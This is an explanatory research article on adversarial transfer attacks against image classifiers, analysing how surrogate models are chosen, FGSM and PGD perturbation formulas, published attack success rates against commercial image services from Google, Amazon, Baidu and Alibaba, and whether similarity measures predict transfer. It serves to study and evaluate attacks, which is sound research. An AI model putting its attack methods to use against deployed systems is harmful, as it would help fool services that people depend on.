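# Surrogate similarity and the prediction of adversarial transfer: accuracy gaps, decision boundaries and other measures

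## What is a transfer attack, and what must a similarity measure predict?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The easiest way to make one is to use the model's parameters to work out which small changes do the most damage. A transfer attack doesn't require access to the parameters of the model under attack, called the target. Instead, the attacker makes the adversarial example on another model whose parameters are available, called the surrogate, and submits it to the target. The example transfers if the target also gives a wrong answer.

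Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that models with different architectures, or with no training data in common, frequently misclassify the same adversarial example. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore does not make it safe. The attacker has to choose a surrogate, and the usual advice is to pick one similar to the target model. But "similar" has no agreed meaning, and different definitions may favor different surrogates.

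Attackers can download a public surrogate model that does roughly the same job as the target, or train one, if necessary on the target's own answers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained their own in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. With 800 queries to each target, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a commercial system from Amazon and 88.94% against one from Google. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used 2,000 label queries for surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters. Other studies, such as *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), do not allow queries while the attacker is preparing the images.

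### Computing the perturbation

Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier, a function with parameters $\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ grows as the classifier puts less probability on the right label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ guides the attack by giving, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

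The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change. Most studies measure it by the maximum norm, under which no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With a budget $\varepsilon$ of 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 becomes 136 where the gradient is positive and 104 where it is negative, however steep the gradient is. Each change has little effect on its own, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and in a linear model the effects add up. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image while the change to each value stays the same.

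One step can go wrong where the gradient turns as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

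Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM on the surrogate, but it does not necessarily transfer better. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional image network) as the surrogate. The basic iterative attack, which is PGD started from the unaltered image, fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The reviewers attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details specific to the surrogate.

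### Untargeted and targeted success

Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and fox, and an attacker starts from a photograph of a cat. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, say "dog", and descends the loss for "dog" instead of ascending the loss for "cat". If the surrogate then returns "dog" but the target model returns "fox", the image succeeds as an untargeted attack on the target model but fails as a targeted one.

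Studies report these outcomes as two rates. The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial examples for which the target model no longer gives the right label. The matching rate, a term from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, is the share for which the target model gives the surrogate's wrong label. For $N$ adversarial examples $x'_i$ with right labels $y_i$ and surrogate's wrong labels $t_i$, and with $g$ as the target model,

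$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) \neq y_i\big], \qquad \text{matching rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) = t_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If ten altered cats bring back four answers of "cat", five of "fox" and one of "dog", the misclassification rate is 60% and the matching rate 10%.

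Real gaps between untargeted and targeted success can be wider than that. One attack in the review by Wang and colleagues, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients, transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 on 96.8% of images when untargeted and 27.2% when targeted. Against a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the rates were 54.3% and 4.4%, even though the targeted version ran for 300 steps and the untargeted one for only ten. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, argue that the two kinds of success have different mechanisms. An untargeted attack can succeed with many directions of change, even random ones, if the target model is sensitive to small changes, but a targeted attack needs a perturbation that contains some features of the chosen class.

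### Why transfer rates from different papers rarely compare

The setup in Wang and colleagues is typical of current practice. They use 1,000 images from a set compatible with ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. The perturbation budget is 16/255 in the maximum norm, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. They generate most of the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and test transfer to seven other ordinary networks and five defences.

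Studies that share much of this setup can still report very different rates. For the basic iterative attack from a ResNet-50 to an Inception-v3, at the same budget, Wang and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 17.7% and Zhao and colleagues report 43.6%. The two studies used different images, and Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks to convergence. The pretrained weights may also have differed; Wang and colleagues warn that recent public weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the older ones. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most. A reader who compared one surrogate's rate from one paper with a second surrogate's rate from the other could easily mistake a difference in procedure for a difference in similarity.

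Budgets differ in how they measure change as well as in how much they allow. Liu and colleagues measured the root mean square change over all pixel values, which averaged about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale across their adversarial images. An attack with a maximum-norm budget of 16 cannot reach that figure, because it cannot change any pixel value by more than 16.

Images that the target model misclassifies even when unaltered can also inflate an attack's success rate. Liu and colleagues kept only images that all five of their models classified correctly, which left just 100. Zhao and colleagues screened their images against their ordinary convolutional networks but not against the defended models. One defended model, whose training included adversarial examples, had an accuracy of 77.8% on the unaltered images, and so an error rate of 22.2%. The "success rate" of PGD against it was 22.1%, practically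 none of which is transfer.

The choice of denominator can matter as much. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as a deeper network on 54.6% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the deeper network. Among the examples that both models got wrong, the figure was 84.6%. Some researchers, including Awad and colleagues, report the target model's remaining accuracy, so a low number means a lot of transfer.

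Label sets cause trouble whenever the target model is a commercial service. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows an unaltered photograph of a baseball that Amazon's service labelled "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Researchers must decide whether that counts as a correct answer, and they will decide differently. Zhao and colleagues mark their figures for Google's image service as not directly comparable with the rest, because the service does not use ImageNet's labels.

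Comparisons between attacks can also mislead when the attacks use different amounts of computation. Several attacks average the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image. Zhao and colleagues found that one such method, with 20 copies, beat an older method with a single copy by 68.62% to 65.38%. When they gave the older method 20 copies, it reached 76.46%. File format can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because an attacker usually has to submit a file and some studies test unrounded pixel values that no image file could hold.

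### Where the advice to use a similar surrogate comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations transfer because they align closely with a model's weights, and models trained for the same task learn similar functions. If that is right, a surrogate whose function is closer to the target model's should yield perturbations that transfer more often. One way to get such a surrogate is to train it on the target model's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* provided early support for the idea, since the surrogates with poorer transfer also had gradients whose signs matched the target model's less often. By 2022, Mao and colleagues could describe a general expectation that the surrogate should resemble the target model, and that architecture, size, pretraining and training data were thought to produce the resemblance. After testing this expectation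 on four commercial image services, they concluded that "Model similarity is not a well-defined concept".

There had been reason for some time to doubt that models from the target's own family make better surrogates. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with adversarial examples made on two related models, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, and on the unrelated VGG-16. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 21% on the examples from ResNet-101, 18% on those from ResNet-152 and 17% on those from VGG-16. With 100 images, these differences are well within chance, so they do not show that VGG-16 is the better surrogate, but the related models had no visible advantage.

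"Similar" could mean any of the following.

- The two models have a small accuracy gap, that is, nearly equal error rates on ordinary inputs (a stricter version also requires them to agree on which inputs they get wrong).
- Their decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another, lie close together.
- Their gradient alignment is high, meaning that the cosine of the angle between their input gradients at the same image is near 1.
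- They rely on the same features, and in particular on the same non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- Their internal activations arrange the same images in the same way, as scored from 0 to 1 by centred kernel alignment (CKA).
- They occupy the same region, or regions of the same shape, in the loss landscape, here the loss as a function of the model's weights.
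- Adversarial examples made on one in fact fool the other, so that transfer itself is the measure.

### Five tests for a similarity measure

A similarity measure is useful to an attacker, or to a defender who wants to know which public models are dangerous, if it predicts transfer. A strong correlation in one experiment is weak evidence that it does, and five questions help explain why.

To predict transfer, a measure must be computable before the attack. The target model's owner or a researcher in a laboratory can use its gradients and activations, but the attacker cannot. An attacker who can send queries can at least compare the two models' answers on ordinary images. An attacker who cannot has only the surrogate and whatever is public about the target model. A measure that can't be computed before the attack may still have the more modest use of explaining transfer afterward.

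A similarity measure should predict transfer for pairs of models that were not used to fit it. Ten models make 90 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 18 of them. If a researcher holds out pairs at random, nearly every model will appear in both the fitting and test data, and a formula can do well just by capturing that a particular network is easy to fool. Holding out whole models is a more reliable test.

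A similarity measure should allow for transfer rates that differ by direction. Goodfellow and colleagues recorded an error rate of 19.6% when they transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary network to one trained to resist such examples, and 40.9% in the other direction. A score that is the same for A and B as for B and A, such as cosine similarity or CKA, cannot predict both figures correctly without further information about each model.

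A similarity measure could easily predict the success rate of untargeted attacks but not targeted ones, or the reverse, because the two rates differ so much. Two models might be vulnerable to the same perturbations, and so share untargeted failures, but differ in which wrong label is nearest.

The hardest question is probably whether the measure adds anything once the target model and the attack algorithm are known. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate both times, Wang and colleagues report an untargeted rate of 7.5% for the basic iterative attack on a vision transformer and one of 98.8% for a much stronger attack on VGG-16. A forecaster who knew only the average vulnerability of each target model and the average strength of each attack would already do rather well. Let $r_{s,t,a}$ be the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target model $t$ under attack $a$, and $m(s,t)$ the similarity score.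 In the simplest form the comparison is between a forecast from the first two terms on the right and a forecast from all three:

$$r_{s,t,a} \approx \tau_t + \kappa_a + \beta\, m(s,t)$$

where $\tau_t$ stands for the target model's vulnerability, $\kappa_a$ for the attack's strength and $\beta$ for the weight on similarity. If the third term does not improve forecasts for new models, the measure has no practical value to an attacker, however well it correlates with transfer on its own.

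A small experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. They used a ResNet-50 and five refined versions of it as surrogates to attack a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and measured how far each surrogate's outputs diverged from the target's. The original ResNet-50 had a divergence of 14.8 and a transfer rate of 79.6%. A refinement that altered how the network handles its activation functions raised the transfer rate by more than 18 percentage points, to 98.1%, but left the divergence at 14.8. The version with the largest divergence, 22.4, also had the highest transfer rate, 99.5%. Six surrogates and one target model are too few to show that similar outputs do not help.

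## What did the study of four commercial image services find about surrogate accuracy?

Mao and colleagues tested whether more accurate surrogates transfer better to live commercial image services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). More accurate surrogates might be expected to resemble these services more closely, because the services are themselves accurate. A change in training that made their surrogates more accurate raised the matching rate but lowered the misclassification rate. They concluded that a definition of surrogate similarity "should not define it via the accuracy gap". The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because accuracy was only one of several things that changed. If their reasoning holds, though, it rules out much more than accuracy as a measure of similarity.

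### How the experiment worked

For object classification, the surrogates sorted photographs into ten ImageNet classes, and for gender classification, they sorted faces into male and female. Google's service does not classify gender, so that task had only three target models. For each task, Mao and colleagues picked 200 images, used each surrogate to alter them, and submitted the altered images to the services.

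The main surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Half were pretrained, meaning they started from a network already trained to classify all of ImageNet, and half were trained from scratch. The training data came in three forms: plain images, images with random rotations, flips and colour changes (data augmentation), and images combined with adversarial examples (adversarial training). There were 18 surrogates in total. With nine attacks and four services, the object task yielded 648 combinations, each with its own misclassification rate and matching rate. The gender task yielded 486.

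The nine attacks are early methods that Zhao and colleagues class as conventional. Five take one or more gradient steps within a fixed perturbation budget: FGSM, PGD, a version of FGSM with a random start, and two attacks that push the image towards the label the surrogate scores as least likely. Three others (DeepFool, BLB and CW2) search for the smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify the image. The last adds up DeepFool's perturbations to get one pattern for all images. The budget was a tenth of the pixel range, about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is well above the limit of 16 in most current studies. Mao and colleagues admit that some of the noise was mildly visible and suggest reading the experiment as a stress test.

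### Deciding when a service is wrong

Mao and colleagues wrote a dictionary for each service by hand because the services' labels do not match the surrogate's ten classes. They went through each service's answers to unaltered images of each class and listed the labels they would accept. For "baseball", they accepted "Baseball Glove", "Team Sport" and "Athlete", among others, and for "engine" they accepted "Motor", "Van" and "Race Car". They then ignored any label with a confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, or below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. They used a lower threshold for Baidu and Aliyun because those services give low scores to many of the labels they return. They chose the thresholds to discard as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered images.

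An altered photograph of a baseball counts as misclassified if no label from the baseball list clears the threshold. It counts as matched if any label from the list for the surrogate's wrong class does. If the surrogate takes the baseball for an engine and a service returns "Athlete" (on the baseball list) with 80% confidence and "Van" (on the engine list) with 60%, the image is matched but not misclassified. With a single label per image, every match would also be an error. Here the matching rate can exceed the misclassification rate, as it did on Aliyun, where the averages were 9.7% and 6.4%. The two rates can therefore differ more than they would in a laboratory test.

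The matching rate also differs slightly from the rate at which attackers get a label they chose. Most of the nine attacks don't target a specific wrong label, so a match means only that the service made the same mistake as the surrogate. BLB and CW2, which do target a chosen label, had lower matching rates than most of the others.

### Pretraining moved the two rates in opposite directions

To separate the influences on transfer, Mao and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the 648 combinations. The model has the same form as the forecast in the previous section, except that pretraining takes the place of a similarity score:

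$$r_{s,t,a} = \tau_t + \kappa_a + \beta\, p_s + (\text{training data}) + (\text{depth}) + \text{error}$$

where $p_s$ is 1 if the surrogate is pretrained and 0 if not. Since every surrogate met every attack and every service, $\beta$ is simply the average rate with pretraining minus the average rate without it.

For the misclassification rate, Mao and colleagues report a $\beta$ of −0.018, and for the matching rate +0.020. Both are several times their standard errors. Together with the services' average rates, these coefficients imply that pretraining lowered the misclassification rate from about 14.9% to 13.1% and raised the matching rate from about 5.6% to 7.6%. In a batch of 200 images, that is roughly four fewer misclassifications and four more matches. Pretraining also raised the surrogates' accuracy by roughly 5%. (One version of the misclassification regression has −0.048 instead of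 −0.018, but the coefficients in that column do not add up to the services' average rates, so it is probably a misprint. The sign is negative in every version.)

In the gender task, pretraining made attacks more successful in both directions. The rate at which services classified altered female faces as male rose by 0.019, and the rate at which they classified altered male faces as female rose by 0.013.

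Mao and colleagues describe the services themselves as similarly accurate on unaltered images, but average transfer rates in the object task differed widely among them.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

If two services are about equally accurate, any surrogate has about the same accuracy gap to both. The gap then cannot explain why Google was more than three times as easy to fool as Aliyun, or why Baidu was weak against untargeted attacks and strong against targeted ones while Aliyun was the reverse. In some ways this is a cleaner objection to the accuracy gap than the pretraining result, but it isn't decisive. A similarity measure might still help an attacker choose among surrogates after allowing for the target model's vulnerability. The thresholds and dictionaries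 also differ between services, and Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services on these figures.

### What follows if similarity is a single number

Pretrained surrogates are closer to the services in accuracy. If a small accuracy gap makes two models similar, and more similarity always helps transfer, then pretraining should have raised both rates. If pretraining instead reduced similarity, both should have fallen. Neither happened, so Mao and colleagues conclude that one of the assumptions must be false, and they reject the one about accuracy.

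In symbols, let $s$ be the similarity between surrogate and target model, and suppose that the misclassification rate $u(s)$ and the matching rate $v(s)$ both increase with $s$. Then any change in $s$ must move $u$ and $v$ in the same direction. The measured changes were

$$\Delta u \approx -0.018, \qquad \Delta v \approx +0.020$$

and no change in $s$ can produce that pair.

The same two numbers would produce this contradiction if $s$ stood for gradient alignment or a CKA score instead of the accuracy gap, the candidate Mao and colleagues had in mind. So if the measurements are sound, the argument refutes the idea that any single number determines both rates by itself.

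Several explanations remain possible. Similarity might have several components, and pretraining might increase one while reducing another. Mao and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which pretraining leads the surrogate to a different local optimum, where its decision boundary is less like the service's but it better captures the direction towards each class. Untargeted and targeted attacks might also need different measures, in which case the accuracy gap could still predict the matching rate, but only that. Or a single score might measure similarity well but not fully predict transfer, because transfer also depends on properties of the surrogate unrelated to resemblance, such as how large a perturbation is needed to make it misclassify an image.

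### Pretraining changed more than accuracy

Mao and colleagues never varied the accuracy gap on its own. Pretrained surrogates had learned from all of ImageNet, whereas unpretrained ones had learned from about 4,000 photographs. The two probably differed in their features, gradients and decision boundaries, and any of these differences, rather than accuracy, could have changed the transfer rates. The argument also relies on the roughly 5% gain in surrogate accuracy, not on a measured gap. Such a gap would be hard to interpret because only the service's accuracy depends on the dictionary and the threshold.

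The number of independent comparisons is much smaller than 648. For the object task, Mao and colleagues kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only the last layer, so the nine pretrained surrogates had only three sets of features, one for each depth. Every surrogate was also tested with the same nine attacks and the same 200 images, against the same services, so the standard errors in the regression are probably too small. An effect of four images in 200 may well be real, but three other pretrained networks might have given a different result.

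For the gender task, Mao and colleagues retrained the whole pretrained network rather than only its last layer, which makes the task less useful as a check. They attribute the better result to the task itself, arguing that telling two classes apart is simpler than telling ten apart and may benefit more from pretraining. The difference in training is at least as good an explanation. Retraining every layer on faces lets the features adapt to the task, which could bring the surrogate closer to a service that does the same job. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they didn't retrain the whole pretrained network for any of the object surrogates.

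A two-class task could not have shown the conflict. If the surrogate labels a female face "male", the service's only possible wrong label is also "male", so the misclassification rate and the matching rate are the same number. The two rates that Mao and colleagues report for gender split that number by the direction of the error, so we cannot infer from the rise in both whether untargeted and targeted success go together. All the evidence for the conflict comes from the ten object classes.

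The dictionaries may also have distorted the results. Mao and colleagues show that a list with too many labels inflates the matching rate and deflates the misclassification rate, and they concede that some lists were too broad. Pretraining moved both rates in the same directions. The study used the same dictionaries for all surrogates, so broad lists alone cannot explain the difference. But pretrained surrogates might have made different mistakes, and if those mistakes fell more often on classes with broad lists, the matching rate would rise without any improvement in the attack. This wouldn't explain the fall in the misclassification rate, which depends only on the list for the correct class.

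### The surrogate mattered less than the attack

A regression's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in an outcome that it explains. For the misclassification rate, $R^2$ was 0.645 with only the four services as predictors. Adding pretraining and the kind of training data raised it to 0.656, and then adding the attack algorithm raised it to 0.899. How Mao and colleagues trained the surrogate therefore explained about 1% of the variation, while the attack algorithm explained about 24%. The training choices explained somewhat more of the variation in the matching rate, raising $R^2$ from 0.382 to 0.430, and the attack algorithm raised it to 0.587.

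The coefficients show a similar pattern. Switching from DeepFool to FGSM raised the misclassification rate by about 12 percentage points, nearly seven times the effect of pretraining. Single-step attacks also did better than their iterative versions, even though the latter use more information about the surrogate.

Mao and colleagues then ran an experiment that casts doubt on how much one can learn about the surrogate from the misclassification rate. Without using the surrogate's gradient, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, and repeated this until the image fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. These images had misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS, well above each service's average over the nine attacks. Across the attacks, the misclassification rate also had a correlation of more than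 0.8 with the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squared changes). Much of the untargeted transfer in this study may simply be the services' sensitivity to a lot of noise.

That suggests the misclassification rate may have dropped because the attacks added less noise. DeepFool, BLB and CW2 stop at the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so the amount of noise they add depends on the surrogate. If smaller perturbations were enough to fool the pretrained surrogates, the services would have received less noise and made fewer errors, regardless of how similar the models were. The regression has no term for perturbation size, so it cannot rule this out.

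Another possible cause is that less accurate surrogates misclassify more images before the attack begins. Mao and colleagues found that adversarial examples made from such images transferred at least as well as the rest for every attack and service, and often much better. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. If pretraining led the surrogate to classify another 5% of the batch correctly, those images would have to transfer about 36 percentage points more often when misclassified than the other images do to produce a difference of 1.8 points. Some of them would also be hard for the services whichever surrogate the attacker used, so they would not contribute to the difference.

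### Deeper surrogates were not steadily better or worse

Mao and colleagues also asked whether the surrogate's depth affects transfer. Demontis and colleagues (2019) had found that simpler surrogates transfer better, but they measured complexity by how much the loss varies, not by the number of layers. Their most complex surrogate, a two-layer network, classified only about 15% of the test images correctly in Mao and colleagues' object task.

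Among the ResNets, depth made almost no difference to either rate in the object task. In the gender task, the 18-layer network did better than the 50-layer one by about two percentage points. Depth made a bigger difference with pretrained VGG networks, which Mao and colleagues tested separately. VGG-16 had a misclassification rate 7.8 percentage points higher than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within a tenth of a point of VGG-11. In a laboratory test against a VGG-16 target model, the 34-layer ResNet did better than the 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.035.

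Mao and colleagues conclude that an intermediate depth works best, and that which depth this is depends on the task and the target model. The ResNet comparison modestly supports this. I am more cautious about the VGG result, because only one of the four networks stands out, and its shallower and deeper neighbours give similar results to each other. That pattern would be unusual for a smooth effect of depth and could instead come from a peculiarity of one network's pretrained weights.

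Combinations of training choices were even harder to interpret. Using augmentation together with pretraining lowered the misclassification rate for objects by 1.4 percentage points beyond their separate effects, but in the gender task the same combination raised the rate at which services misclassified male faces as female by 2.7 points. Mao and colleagues advise attackers to proceed by trial and error.

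### What later tests on commercial services add

These results describe the services as they were in about 2022, and Amazon has said its service keeps learning from new data. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested three of the four services again, using Mao and colleagues' code. Their surrogates were ImageNet classifiers they had fine-tuned on ten classes. Some of the success rates at a budget of 16/255 are below, written as untargeted/targeted.

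| Surrogate's training | AWS | Baidu | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4% / 23.8% | 53.8% / 16.6% | 52.2% / 6.4% |
| CutMix (augmentation that pastes images together) | 10.8% / 23.0% | 35.0% / 11.2% | 29.2% / 3.0% |
| Adversarial training, small budget | 24.0% / 33.2% | 60.4% / 27.6% | 82.6% / 13.8% |
| Adversarial training, large budget | 16.0% / 27.6% | 53.4% / 17.0% | 60.0% / 5.0% |
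| Zhang and colleagues' combined method | 28.4% / 36.2% | 63.8% / 28.0% | 93.4% / 18.0% |

The untargeted and targeted rates mostly rise and fall together here. When they move in opposite directions, at least one of the two changes is small. For example, adversarial training with a large budget raised the untargeted rate on Aliyun and lowered the targeted one. The split between the rates that Mao and colleagues found may therefore be specific to pretraining, or to how they did it, rather than general to attacks on commercial services. This test does not repeat their comparison, because all its surrogates were pretrained.

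Zhang and colleagues do contradict Mao and colleagues on augmentation and adversarial training. Mao and colleagues saw no strong link between either one and transfer, while Zhang and colleagues found that strong augmentation usually reduced transfer and mild adversarial training clearly increased it. The frozen layers may explain some of the disagreement, since adversarial training can't do much to a network if only its last layer can change. In their laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate. The correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.29 across 24 combinations of target model and budget.

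The AWS results also give reason to doubt the scoring. For the standard surrogate, the targeted rate was 23.0% at a budget of 8/255 and 23.8% at twice that budget. If the attack were really steering the service towards a chosen label, doubling the budget should have raised the rate more. Many of these matches probably come from AWS's long lists of labels and would occur without any attack. If so, the matching rates in the original study may also include some of these chance matches, although its average for AWS was only 3.8%.

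The largest change in accuracy comes from the refined surrogates of Zhao and colleagues. In the experiment described in the previous section, the version of ResNet-50 that transferred best classified only 34.9% of the test images correctly. The original, which transferred worst, classified all of them correctly, because Zhao and colleagues had chosen only images it classified correctly. On Google's service, the refined surrogate reached 79%, while plain PGD on the original reached 55%. A model can evidently lose most of its accuracy and become a better surrogate, at least for untargeted attacks. But the refinement was tuned for transfer, so this doesn't show that lower accuracy helps.

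Changing the attack while keeping the same surrogate has also produced large gains on Google's service. *StyLess* (2023) reports that, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, improving a strong existing attack raised its untargeted success rate from 75.6% to 85.2%. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) also used a ResNet-50 and reports that a change of attack raised the number of targeted successes from 232 to 342 out of 500 images. It counted an attack as successful if the chosen label appeared among the ten that Google returned. This is more lenient than Mao and colleagues' scoring, so the rates are not comparable with the 10% in the original study. Within each comparison, the surrogate and the target model stayed the same, and so did any similarity between them. The change of attack alone raised the success rate by 10 percentage points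 in one case and 22 in the other, compared with about two for pretraining.

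## What can accuracy and agreement on ordinary inputs tell us about transfer?

Even without the experiment on commercial services, there would be a simple reason to doubt the accuracy gap: two models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different images. Suppose each classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, so that the gap is zero. If both fail on the same ten images, they are right and wrong together throughout. If they fail on different images, exactly one of them is right on 20 of the 100. For error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ that add up to no more than 1, the share $d$ of images on which exactly one model is right satisfies

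$$|e_1 - e_2| \le d \le e_1 + e_2$$

The accuracy gap between two models is the smallest share of images on which they can differ in correctness. A large gap therefore proves that the models behave differently, but a gap of zero is weak evidence that they behave alike. The largest possible difference shrinks as models improve, and two models with 99% accuracy can differ in correctness on at most 2% of images. But this limit is the same for every pair of such models, so it doesn't help an attacker choose among them.

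### Which images, and which wrong labels

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image networks and people fail on the same images. They start from the error overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two accurate models have a high overlap by chance alone, so they correct for the overlap $c_{\text{exp}}$ that two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would have if their errors were independent:

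$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

They call $\kappa$ error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is correct.

For two models with 90% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they share $k$ of their ten errors on 100 images, the overlap is $0.80 + 0.02k$ and $\kappa$ is $(k-1)/9$. So $\kappa$ is 1 with ten shared errors, 0 with one (the number expected by chance), and about −0.11 with none. Each additional shared error raises $\kappa$ by about 0.11, so 100 images are too few for a precise estimate when the models make so few mistakes.

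Geirhos and colleagues also used harder images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, on which networks make more errors. Convolutional networks tended to fail on the same images whatever their design. The pair with the highest score, 0.793, was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and differ greatly in depth. If most candidate surrogates score high against the target model, the score is of little use for telling good ones from bad ones.

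Error consistency has another drawback for targeted attacks, because it counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong labels. Label disagreement, the share of images to which the two models give different labels, counts these cases as disagreements. An attacker can estimate it from queries without knowing the correct labels, but it does not correct for chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a score for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They also use the models' probabilities instead of just their top answers. The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

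$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $o$ runs over the $K$ options, and $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that model $j$ assigns to the correct option. The final score has the same form as $\kappa$.

The table applies all three measures to two models that each have 90% accuracy on ten classes and put all their probability on one label for each input. The accuracy gap is zero in every row.

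| How the errors fall | Label disagreement | Error consistency | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, same wrong labels | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Same images, different wrong labels | 10% | 1 | 0.47 |
| Independent, with random wrong labels | 18.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Different images | 20% | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Because the score uses probabilities, it can be low even for two identical models. If a model puts 0.9 on the right answer to every two-option question, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The expected agreement is also 0.82, so the score is 0. An exact copy is the best surrogate an attacker could have, so a low score may mean that the models are unsure rather than that the surrogate is poor.

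Neither study was designed to predict adversarial transfer. Goel and colleagues studied language models that grade or train other models. When they trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, the strong model's gain correlated at −0.85 with the similarity of the two models, but at −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. Researchers who found a high correlation between agreement and transfer would also need to control for the accuracy gap before concluding that agreement itself predicts transfer.

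### Perfect agreement without transfer

Suppose the two models gave the same answer on every test image. Transfer could still be zero, as a small example shows. Take two linear classifiers that answer "cat" when their score is positive and "dog" when it is negative:

$$a(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sum_{i=2}^{101} x_i, \qquad b(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sum_{i=102}^{201} x_i$$

In ordinary images, let $x_1$ be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let the other 200 values be 0. For each of these images, both models then give the same score as each other and the right label.

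Now apply FGSM to a cat, with $a$ as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 0.1. The attack lowers $x_1$ to 0.9 and each of the 100 other values that $a$ uses to −0.1, which takes another 1 off the score. Model $a$ ends at −0.1 and answers "dog". Model $b$ does not use those 100 values, so its score is 0.9 and it still answers "cat". The same happens in the other direction. Both models are easy to fool and they never disagree on ordinary images, yet no adversarial example made this way transfers. (Error consistency is undefined here, because models without errors have an expected overlap of 1 and the formula divides by zero.)

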